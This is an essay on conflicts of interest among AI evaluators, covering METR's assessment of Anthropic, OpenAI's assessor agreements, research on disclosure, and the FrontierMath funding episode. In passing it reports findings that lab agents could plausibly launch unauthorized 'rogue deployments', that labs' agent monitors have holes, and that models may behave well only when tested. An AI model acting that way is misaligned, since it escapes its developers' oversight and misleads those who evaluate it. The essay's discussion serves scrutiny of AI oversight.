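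METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

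The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

A sceptic with only the public evidence could reasonably believe that Anthropic had sped up by 20% or 40%. METR settled on a speed-up of about two times, partly because of evidence that outsiders can't see, but its team wasn't unanimous and it said that 1.3 times or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. He also notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Readers can therefore check very little of what is perhaps the report's most alarming conclusion.

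METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the pace doubled, Anthropic would have worked at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The company's staff had no agreed view on this. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, because someone can write code 12 times faster and still spend most of the week waiting for a training run. An evaluator who mainly wanted to please the staff, or to frighten the public, could have given that number much more weight.

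Another reason to trust the estimate is that METR doesn't seem to have expected it. Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that one researcher now on its staff had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who weigh ambiguous evidence with a conclusion already in mind usually end up closer to that conclusion.

The declared conflict, one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic, matters more here than it would in most settings because the team was small, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't redo the work. To judge the conflict's effect, readers would also need to know what that person worked on and whether the talks began before or after the team had reached its view. Few people will ask about either. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown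 calls* (2026) introduced METR simply as "an independent monitoring group".

### What OpenAI allows its assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

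Anthropic and OpenAI have thus kept similar powers over what is published, and differ more in which organisations they give access. Anthropic gave one organisation very broad access. It is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, which it pays, and said in October that it was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. OpenAI spreads the work across more organisations, but agreeing the scope with them lets the company influence which questions they ask. An assessor allowed to examine only how OpenAI monitors its agents could write an honest, favourable report and miss a serious problem in how it trains them.

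Delaying a report can matter as much as redacting it. If an assessor finds a flaw in March, OpenAI releases the model in April and the report comes out in June, even an unredacted report is too late for anyone deciding in May whether to rely on the model. OpenAI can only ask for a delay, but an assessor who hopes to be invited back may feel unable to refuse.

The four assessors have different ties, which is to OpenAI's credit. METR takes no cash from labs, while Apollo normally charges them. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, and Transluce has financial links to Anthropic through its donors. If all four reached the same conclusion about OpenAI, no single tie would easily explain it. A harsh verdict from Transluce and Goodfire alone would deserve more caution, while their praise would be stronger evidence than praise from the other two.

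In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), researchers asked labs to bring in several organisations with different expertise and to let them say publicly where they disagreed with each other and with the company's staff. Published disagreements would be especially useful because they would show readers which conclusions depend on who was judging. Having several organisations helps less if they have all worked from the same internal documents or learned the job from one another.

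The signatories also said that embedded evaluators shouldn't belong to a lab, answer to its management, do other significant business with it or accept rewards that depend on their findings. If Apollo ever sold its monitoring product to a lab it was assessing, it would probably not meet this standard. The letter's minimum conditions don't mention donations from lab employees, though they require evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts in general. The Forum isn't neutral here, since Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

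### The AEF-1 standard and its gaps

The Forum's main attempt to define independence is AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations that it published in December 2025. Three of its clauses deal with conflicts of interest. Under clause 2.2, the lab must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Under clause 2.3, evaluators must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Clause 2.4 requires them to disclose clearly any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. It also has more specific items, including one on shares and one on whether any evaluator is also working for the lab or a direct competitor.

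Bak-Coleman thinks this leaves out far too much. He first complains that the question about jobs covers only the present, so METR could tick "No" despite the job talks.

His second complaint is that OpenAI could control an evaluator assessing Anthropic without breaching clause 2.2, which covers only the lab under assessment. The evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid the arrangement. Goodfire would have a milder form of this conflict when assessing Anthropic's rivals, if Anthropic still owns part of it.

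He also objects that the standard is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues, that it can't stop a lab from using future access to pressure evaluators, and that donors can own undisclosed stakes in AI companies. To show how these gaps can combine, he imagines a brother and sister who found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluator funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

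The word "specific" matters because the general duty to disclose potential conflicts would plainly require the brother to declare all of it. If he were willing to ignore that duty, he could lie on a checklist too. METR's job talks became public because METR disclosed them, alongside the box marked "No", so the general rule worked in the case that Bak-Coleman uses against the standard.

Specific questions still help with people who wouldn't lie but might not volunteer a tie. An evaluator who has had one friendly lunch with a lab's recruiter may not think of it as a conflict, or may prefer not to. "Have you discussed a job with this company in the past year?" is much harder to answer wrongly by accident. Medical journals have asked about recent ties for years. Bak-Coleman points out that the medical editors' policy is about a page long, while AEF-1 is around 19. He also notes that nearly all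 of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, and roughly a third are to work by the Forum's own members.

The Forum could quickly meet some of his objections by adding questions about past jobs, job offers and rivals' control. Covering donors' holdings would take more work, since an evaluator may not know what its donors own, but it could ask the largest ones. No standard for evaluators can settle the problem of future access, because the lab decides whether to grant it.

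### Whether METR can check Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that labs should let in evaluators such as METR, and compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges replied with a furious essay. His main objection, among several, was that METR's staff are socially too close to the people they would be checking.

Gyges thought METR was far too small. It had told journalists it had about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models. Anthropic has more than 5,000 staff, so each of the six METR employees there would have to monitor over 800 people. Gyges also doubted that METR was financially independent. The tokens it accepts would be worth many millions of dollars if it sold them, though he was sure it never would. He traced ten million dollars of its funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That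 money had come from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He suspected that everyone had understood where the money would end up, but admitted he couldn't prove it.

Gyges's best point is that Anthropic has power over METR. It can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors, because the law put them there. Anthropic would have this power even if METR's staff had never met anyone from Anthropic and had no financial connection with it. The financial ties are weaker evidence, because although ten million dollars is a lot, METR's recent fundraising suggests that it could survive without a grant of that size. Gyges also accuses Amodei of deliberately trying to sabotage regulation, but none of these facts shows that he did.

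METR can fairly answer that it never claimed to be a bank supervisor. It had said some years earlier that it didn't mean to present its work as auditing or meaningful oversight. If the comparison misled people, the fault lies mostly with Amodei, though Gyges blames METR for not correcting him.

METR's defenders can also cite a shortage of expertise. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests of advanced models can go wrong, including when a model behaves well only because it is being tested. Many people who know this learned it at a lab or from friends at one. A panel of accountants would have fewer ties to Anthropic but might not notice that a test was worthless. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about both the state of the science and evaluators' independence, and these doubts are connected. Courtroom experts leaned less towards their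 own side when they used an instrument that left little to judgement. As long as AI evaluation depends heavily on expert judgement, it needs experts, and their ties do more damage. Better tests would help with both problems, which may be why a policy chief at Hugging Face told reporters that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

The other reply is that METR has published many unfavourable findings about labs. In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote that it did not think Anthropic's February risk report adequately supported its conclusion. It has also found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which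 they would operate without their developers' permission, though the agents couldn't have made these deployments hard to shut down. In November METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, although the company said they hadn't.

This record deserves some weight, but less than it first seems to. Findings about holes in a lab's monitoring may be embarrassing, but they also help the lab fix those holes. In both of its reviews of Anthropic's reports on automated research, METR criticised the argument or the wording but agreed that the risk was low. A lab can tolerate such criticism, which may even make the reassurance more convincing. The finding about rogue deployments is stronger evidence of independence because it concerns the danger itself, but it covered four companies at once, so none of them had a particular reason to retaliate. METR would face a harder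 test if it decided that one lab's newest model was too dangerous to release and the lab disagreed.

### When a lab's own model does the work

METR used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis, so Anthropic's models presumably helped to analyse the evidence about Anthropic. A model has no financial stake in the findings, but its training could bias it in favour of the company that made it. Training could also bias it against the company, if the company overcorrected in trying to make it impartial.

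How much this matters depends on the task. If a model writes a program that fits a curve to benchmark scores, a person can read the program and run it again. A summary of fifteen interviews is riskier, because the model could leave out an awkward remark and nobody would notice without reading the transcripts. The same question applies to critics of the labs. Bak-Coleman disclosed that he used AI extensively to build his chart of the connections between evaluators, donors and companies.

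Favouritism of this kind would be fairly easy to test for. A researcher could write 100 descriptions of a lab's conduct, make two copies of each, one naming Anthropic and one naming another company but otherwise identical, and ask Claude which copy describes the more responsible company. If Claude had no preference, it would choose the Anthropic copy about 50 times, and the chance of it doing so 60 or more times would be about 3%. The researcher would then need to repeat the test with models from OpenAI and Google. If they chose the Anthropic copy just as often, the likely cause would be the company's reputation in the text that all the models learned from. If only Claude favoured the Anthropic copy, the more likely explanation would be its training at Anthropic.

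An evaluator worried about this could repeat the analysis with a rival's model. That may be impossible inside a lab, since Anthropic is unlikely to let anyone send its most confidential data to OpenAI. METR could use an openly available model on its own computers, or have people check a random sample of what Claude had done. Both would take time, and METR had two and a half people for eleven weeks.

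## When and how to disclose a tie

Readers know that one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic only because METR told them. METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Most organisations also rely on disclosure. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that it is the one constant in policies as different as accounting reform and financial regulation. Disclosure may be popular more because it is easy and lets everyone keep their ties than because of any evidence that it works.

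### What disclosure is for

Disclosure is useful mainly because it lets readers decide how much less to trust a reviewer who has a tie. In the earlier example with invented figures, a reviewer's verdict that a lab kept a commitment should raise a reader's belief from 50% to 82% if the reviewer has no tie, and to 62% if she has one. Suppose half of all reviewers have ties and nobody reveals which half. A favourable verdict should then raise belief to 70%, whoever gives it. This gives tied reviewers more credibility than they deserve and untied reviewers less. People without ties therefore have a good reason to want a rule that makes everyone declare whether they have any.

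Disclosure may also deter people from acquiring ties. A researcher who would have to mention a consulting fee from OpenAI whenever she wrote about the company might turn it down. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest avoided it more often when disclosure was possible or compulsory.

Laws requiring disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors have had mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) describes a Massachusetts law that reduced prescriptions of both branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. This wasn't obviously an improvement, because if company money had been biasing doctors, one would expect them to switch from branded drugs to generics rather than prescribe less of both. A 2012 federal law had little effect on the average payment, and companies ended up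 paying more money to fewer doctors. Another study of state laws found that payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Disclosure may therefore deter the people with the least at stake.

Disclosing a tie also helps an author keep readers' trust. If she doesn't mention that her brother works at Google DeepMind and a critic discovers it a year later, readers will wonder what else she left out. Even a selfish author therefore has a reason to disclose a tie if she thinks someone might find out about it.

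### Advisers and a jar of coins

The best-known experiment on disclosure suggests that it can leave people worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked participants to guess the value of the coins in a jar, and paid them more for accurate guesses. Participants saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was high, and only some of the participants advised by the second group were told about that incentive.

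| How the researchers paid the adviser | Average advice | Average guess by the listener | Listener's discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| For an accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| For a high guess, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| For a high guess, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Listeners who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by an extra $2.67, but the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4. Disclosure therefore raised listeners' guesses, and they earned less money while their advisers earned more.

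Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated. Some may have expected listeners to discount their advice and exaggerated to compensate, as a seller raises the asking price when expecting a buyer to haggle. Others may have felt that listeners who had been fairly warned had only themselves to blame, which psychologists call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

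The effect on listeners is less certain. Sunita Sah repeated the 2011 work in 2019 and found little or no sign that disclosure made listeners guess higher, guess less accurately or discount more. She regarded this as matching the original, and FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists her attempt as successful. So disclosure may not usually harm listeners, but it doesn't seem to help them much.

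Disclosing a tie in person can put pressure on people to follow the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), advisers recommended the worse of two lotteries, which would earn them a bonus. People who were told about the bonus trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it. Refusing would have looked like accusing the adviser of dishonesty, and some people felt they should help the adviser get the money. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the bonus, or when people could choose in private or change their minds later.

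Most people who judge AI labs do so in writing, which readers can ignore without embarrassment. But the experiment is relevant to private briefings. If an Anthropic employee tells a minister in person that she owns shares and then argues against a new law, the minister may find it awkward to disagree. To reduce the awkwardness, an official could circulate a list of everyone's ties the day before, and the minister could put off the decision until the employee has left.

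### When disclosure helps

Later experiments found benefits under more realistic conditions. Church and Kuang (2009) reported that disclosure reduced bias when investors could punish advisers who misled them. When Koch and Schmidt (2010) had the same people deal with each other repeatedly, so that advisers had a reputation to lose, the harmful effect went away. Sah later found that disclosure could make advisers less biased in settings such as medicine, where it reminded them of their duty to put the client first.

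Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the good results carry over to medicine. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A listener who sees the contents of the jar counted after every round soon learns whom to distrust, but a patient may never find out whether a different drug would have been better, and the doctor's recommendation was probably sincere.

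Claims about AI labs are closer to the doctor's case. If an employee says that a release was safe and nothing goes wrong, she may have been right or the company may have been lucky. But some claims do get tested. Anthropic's employees said that the company would pause if its safeguards weren't ready, and anyone could later see that it had dropped that promise. Disclosure should therefore help most with claims that will prove right or wrong within a year or two, especially if readers go back and check.

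Honest people are also less likely than the paid advisers to exaggerate to offset the discount they expect others to apply to their claims. They may still be prone to moral licensing if declaring their shares makes them feel they have dealt with the problem. An author can guard against this by writing the disclosure before the argument and then rereading the argument as a critic would.

Even a careful reader needs to know more than that a tie exists. In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, Don Moore, one of the researchers who ran the coin experiment, says that people find it very hard to give meaning to disclosures. They may guess that a doctor's outside relationship influences him, but they can't tell by how much. Moore concluded that eliminating conflicts would be better than just disclosing them. That is often impossible, but a disclosure can at least include details that help readers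 decide how much to discount what the person says.

### What journals and conferences require

Medical journals have the most developed rules. Many use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, on which authors list all support for the article itself, however old, and any grants, consulting fees, paid travel, shares and other ties from the previous 36 months. *PNAS* uses a 48-month window. Anivive, a company that develops medicines, restates the American government's rules for health research in its *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* (2026). Those rules set a threshold in dollars.

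Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, expects authors to disclose who funded the work and any other relevant financial ties from the previous 36 months. Reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, so the disclosure appears only in the final version. ICML and ICLR, the other two main conferences, have focused more on conflicts between authors and reviewers, such as a shared employer.

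| Rule | How far back | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Medical editors' form | 36 months, with no limit for support for the article | Authors answer a separate question about each kind of tie |
| *PNAS* | 48 months | The longest general window of the five |
| NeurIPS | 36 months | Covers money, so most friendships fall outside it |
| AIS, the information-systems society | Five years for co-authors, no fixed limit for a doctoral supervisor | Counts close friends and family |
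| American health-research rules | 12 months for payments | Ignores small sums; includes a spouse and dependent children |

AIS recommends that journals use standard phrases, so that the same tie doesn't sound sinister in one paper and trivial in another. It also advises authors to update their declarations if something changes during review, which would cover a job offer that arrives after they submit. Penalties for breaking the rules range from a warning to retracting the paper and notifying the author's employer.

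All these rules apply to papers, but people argue about AI labs mainly in blog posts, open letters, podcasts and newspaper articles, where no editor makes them fill in a disclosure form. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the norms for disclosing company funding lenient even in academic research on technology.

### What newsrooms tell their readers

News organisations have no common form of disclosure either, but in stories about AI many include a sentence about their own ties. The *New York Times* mentions that it has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. The Associated Press has told readers about its licensing agreement with OpenAI. *Vox* has disclosed that its publisher had a deal with OpenAI and that a foundation supporting its Future Perfect section got most of its money from an early investor in Anthropic. *TIME* has told readers that Salesforce, whose chief executive owns the magazine,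 invested in Anthropic.

The *Times* has a reason to be harsh on OpenAI because it is suing the company, and publishers with licensing deals have a reason to be gentle. Readers can usually work out which way a tie might bias coverage, but not how large the tie is. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that its owner's deal with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The disclosure it has often added to its stories mentions a content-licensing partnership but not its value.

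Individual journalists can be more specific. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tells readers that his partner works at Anthropic and links to a longer ethics statement. On *Hard Fork*, a *Times* podcast, he and his co-host Kevin Roose regularly disclosed this relationship and the newspaper's lawsuit before discussing AI companies. Newton's tie also matters in stories about OpenAI, because Anthropic gains when its rival looks bad, so disclosing it only in stories about Anthropic would not be enough.

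Regular listeners probably stop noticing a sentence they have heard fifty times, which is a reason to vary the wording when a tie matters more than usual, for example when a story concerns the team the partner works on. Every episode still needs the sentence because each one has some new listeners.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original, extremely hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch AI, a research group, released it in November 2024 and reported that the best models could solve less than 2% of it. Epoch kept most of the problems private, because a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without being good at mathematics.

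On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on Epoch's benchmark. On the same day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Few people noticed until January, when a former Epoch contractor wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

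Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted the group had made a mistake. The contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who had contributed substantially told her they hadn't known OpenAI would have access that others lacked. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

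Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. Epoch was preparing a further check with 50 problems, and would give OpenAI the questions but not the answers. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. That score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the company had announced its figure for a different version of the model, run with more computing power, and the two tests didn't use exactly the same set of problems. But anyone who already felt misled would find that explanation harder to accept.

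Disclosing the money alone would not have been enough, because the more important fact was that one of the companies being tested could see most of the answers. A reader who learned in November only that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark might have worried that Epoch would favour OpenAI's models, which is hard to do when a computer marks the answers. Epoch could have covered everything in a sentence such as "OpenAI paid for these problems and can see most of the solutions, but has promised not to train on them".

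By the time Epoch wanted to be open, it had already signed a contract giving up the right. An organisation that accepts a lab's money or access should settle what it may disclose before it signs, because afterwards it can only ask the lab for permission.

Some of the anger was about the arrangement and some was about the secrecy. Rival companies could have objected to OpenAI's private access even if Epoch had announced it on the first day. The mathematicians mostly complained that nobody had told them about it, so they couldn't decide for themselves whether to help.

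### Seventeen authors and five missing affiliations

Casper and colleagues criticised the policy article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) for leaving out company affiliations. The article listed its seventeen authors' universities but not the company ties of five of them. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together.ai), Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl) and Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale).

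None of this was secret, and many AI researchers would have recognised the names. But the article was for policymakers, who might reasonably have taken it for the view of seventeen academics with no financial stake. Casper's team argues that they might have interpreted it very differently if they had seen the affiliations.

In October 2024 the authors added a note: "Several authors have unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation." It also said that the article reflected only their personal views. The note is almost useless to a reader deciding how much to discount the article because of these ties. She can't tell which of the seventeen authors have them, with which companies, or whether a tie is a day's consulting or a founder's stake, though naming the companies would have taken about as many words. She may end up distrusting the twelve authors who had nothing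 to add.

The ties may have had little effect on the article. Its recommendations are mild, and Casper's team complains that its milestones are "extremely easy to agree with".

### Which ties to mention

METR's reasonable-outsider test also works well outside METR. An author should disclose a tie if a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the work materially less. METR also considers any steps the conflicted person took to address the tie, but it is safer to ignore those when deciding whether to disclose, because readers can't take into account precautions they don't know about.

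The author applies the test to herself, and she may misjudge how her tie looks, just as advisers in the experiment on company valuations greatly underestimated how much their role had shifted their estimates. She can ask someone with the opposite sympathies, such as a critic of the lab if she works there or someone who likes the lab if she campaigns against it. If the two disagree, MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* has a sensible rule: "When in doubt, disclose."

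**Small ties.** People rarely need to disclose index funds. If Anthropic made up 2% of a fund in which someone had $50,000, a 10% rise in Anthropic's share price would earn her $100. Coefficient Giving's policy on staff investments leaves out index funds but includes individual shares and bets on prediction markets. The American health-research rules ignore a researcher's stake in a listed company if her shares and the past year's payments from the company total $5,000 or less, but they count any shares in a private company. The $5,000 threshold seems reasonable for a well-paid professor but rather high for a student.

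Nobody needs to disclose that they pay for a chatbot or once accepted a meal from a lab at a conference. Researchers should disclose free access that would otherwise cost thousands of dollars, particularly if they couldn't do the research without it. Listing every tie makes a disclosure less useful, because a reader who has to get through twenty trivial ties may miss the important one.

Three or four years is a good default window for disclosing past jobs, grants and fees. Bak-Coleman points out that the checklist for METR's report on four companies left out one contributor's recent job at OpenAI, which any of the journals' windows would have covered. But the window should apply only to ties that have ended. Someone who left a lab eight years ago and still owns its shares has a current tie, as does someone who is still angry about being fired. Prospective ties count too, so an author who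 is discussing a job should disclose the talks even if there is no offer yet.

**Partners and friends.** The relationship, the company and the kind of work usually matter more than the person's name. "My husband is an engineer at OpenAI" tells readers nearly everything they need, and he may not want strangers to look him up. The name matters if the person is powerful enough to change how much readers should discount the author's view. Holden Karnofsky, for example, would have misled readers if he had described his marriage to Anthropic's president as "a relative works at Anthropic". For friends, closeness matters more than how long they have known each other. An author needn't list everyone she knows at a lab, but she should mention a friend who made the decision she is defending, or one whose friendship she would hate to lose. If the friend won't let her disclose even that, she can write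 about something else.

**Confidential ties.** An author who can't give details can often say that a restriction exists and how it affected the work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) do this well in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. They say its feedback led to small changes, mainly to wording, and changed none of their conclusions. They also say they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the wider access it later gave METR.

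Disclosure is harder when a company redacts something. In its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR explained that some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what the company wanted to hide. It still told readers that its descriptions covered every redaction important to its conclusions, which lets them see roughly how much they are taking on trust.

Sometimes the relationship itself is confidential. METR (2026) says that its confidentiality policy covers funding and relationships with labs as well as technical secrets, and sorts this information into six levels, from public to tightly restricted. Keeping a planned project secret may be harmless, but hiding a relationship with a company that METR is publicly assessing would be much worse, because readers wouldn't know to allow for it. An author who can't reveal even that a relevant tie exists shouldn't publish a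 verdict on that company.

A short post needs only a short disclosure, such as "I work at Google DeepMind". It belongs in the post itself, because people share screenshots without the author's profile. Disclosing once per discussion is enough. An employee doesn't need to mention the tie when posting about football, but should when writing "the new Gemini is great" or "OpenAI's safety report is a joke". Someone paid by a group that campaigns against AI companies should do the same, because her followers may know where she works but her wider audience won't.

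### A vague disclosure rewritten

METR's statement that its staff have "strong social ties" to lab employees is more candid than most, and even Gyges praises it for that. But readers can't tell from it how many staff have these ties, which companies their friends work for, or whether any of those staff worked on the assessment. They therefore don't know whether to discount the assessment heavily or hardly at all.

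Suppose an invented evaluator has assessed Anthropic's safeguards and drafted a similar sentence: "Some of our staff have friends at AI companies." A better version would state the tie, its size, the direction in which it might bias the work, and what the evaluator did about it. It would also report what the precaution turned up, so that readers could see whether it was more than a formality:

> Five people wrote this report. The one who led our interviews has been close friends for six years with a manager on the Anthropic team that built these safeguards, and they meet most weeks. None of the five owns shares in an AI company or has discussed a job with one in the past four years. The friendship is more likely to have made us too lenient than too harsh. The interviewer therefore took no part in rating the safeguards, and a colleague with no friends at Anthropic reread all twelve transcripts.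 She found two critical remarks missing from our summary. We added them and lowered one rating from "strong" to "adequate".

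## When disclosure is not enough

The hypothetical evaluator with a close friend at Anthropic disclosed the friendship and also took no part in rating the safeguards. Stepping aside from a judgement because of a tie is called recusal, and it is one of several remedies that go further than disclosure. They all have drawbacks, usually expense or lost knowledge, so a tie alone isn't enough to justify them.

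People with ties to an AI lab need to recuse themselves from decisions and official verdicts about it, but not from arguments. An OpenAI employee can publish a defence of a release, but she shouldn't sit on a committee that certifies it as safe, because people will rely on the committee's verdict without hearing her reasons. Universities already treat conflicts of interest as a matter of degree. MIT tells its researchers that it can often manage a conflict so that the work continues, but that some conflicts must be eliminated.

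### When a tie should bar someone from judging

The case for barring someone from judging a lab's conduct is strongest when she has a large stake in the lab, her verdict rests mostly on private judgement, outsiders can't check it, and someone without the tie could replace her.

The size of a stake depends on how much the evaluator could gain or lose from the verdict. An evaluator who earns $200,000 and is discussing an $800,000 job at the lab could miss out on an extra $600,000 a year by losing its goodwill, which is far more than most people hold in any one company's shares. Private judgement matters because a tie probably biases an overall verdict more than a computer-calculated score. If outsiders can repeat the work, they can correct a biased result.

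Whether to replace a tied reviewer can depend on who is available instead. In the earlier example with invented figures, a well-informed reviewer without ties would raise accuracy from 69% to 85%, but a poorly informed one would lower it to 60%.

| Case | Stake | Can outsiders check? | Sensible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator in job talks with a lab, weighing evidence the lab will redact | Large | Hardly | Leaves the assessment, or postpones the talks |
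| Owner of Google shares running a published test on Google's model | Depends on the holding | Yes | Discloses the shares, and someone else repeats the test |
| Anthropic engineer on a panel that sets safety standards | Large | Partly | Advises but doesn't vote |
| Adviser to xAI whom a funder asks to rate Anthropic | Moderate | Hardly | Steps aside |
| Academic whose pension fund holds a little of everything | Trivial | Either way | Judges as normal |

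By these criteria, the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic should not have helped reach the verdict on Anthropic. METR's team was small, so losing a member would have hurt, but the job talks could have waited until the report was out, a delay of a few weeks at most.

### Remedies and their costs

Recusal is the easiest remedy to announce and also to do badly. Someone who leaves a meeting before the vote may already have chosen the tests, drafted the summary and told her colleagues what she thinks. Recusal works best when she steps aside before the review starts and a colleague can take over the whole task.

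Divestment, giving up a financial stake to remove a conflict of interest, can be expensive. The seller may owe tax immediately and misses any later rise in the price. The American government lets officials who have to sell postpone the tax if they put the money into government bonds or broad funds. Under a similar rule for safety staff at labs, the decision would no longer be left to people like Carlsmith, who kept his shares and planned to reconsider if his role changed. But selling shares doesn't remove loyalty, and the advisers on a flat fee were biased even though they owned no stake.

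Waiting periods between jobs can apply in either direction. A researcher who moves from a lab to an evaluation group brings friendships and old assumptions that fade slowly. A researcher at an evaluation group who hopes to move to a lab has a reason to please it now. A rule that nobody may join a lab within a year of assessing it addresses the second problem directly, because the lab can't quickly reward a favorable report with a job. The rule can make it harder for evaluation groups to recruit, since good researchers may not take a job that closes off the best-paying employers for a year after they leave. A group could reduce this problem by barring only moves to labs the person had personally assessed.

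The heart specialists' rule lets a panelist with industry ties discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. AHA/ACC's *Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2025), the procedures of two American cardiology bodies, aims to keep industry's influence out of guidelines while still drawing on the knowledge of experts who have ties to it. But an expert who can't vote can still persuade the members who can. If three of a panel's nine members have ties and know far more than the rest, the other six may simply vote as the three advise. The members without ties could protect themselves by writing down their own views before the discussion. That should help, because students who read the lawsuit before learning which side they were on made less biased guesses.

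If everyone is biased, one option is to make use of the biases by choosing reviewers with opposing ties. Suppose the tied reviewer from the earlier example is joined by one who is tied to a rival and has the opposite bias. If they judge independently, they will agree in only about 40% of cases, but when they agree they will be right 97% of the time. When they disagree, a reader can learn nothing from their verdicts, and somebody has to look at the evidence. The practical obstacle is confidentiality, since Anthropic is unlikely to show its training methods to someone with a stake in OpenAI. It could more easily accept a known critic who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

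Unlike these remedies, separating the people who pay the evaluator from the people under assessment changes who does the hiring. Good experimental evidence from an unexpected setting supports this approach.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced pollution audits for factories. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

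Nobody involved thought the audit system worked. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

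Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
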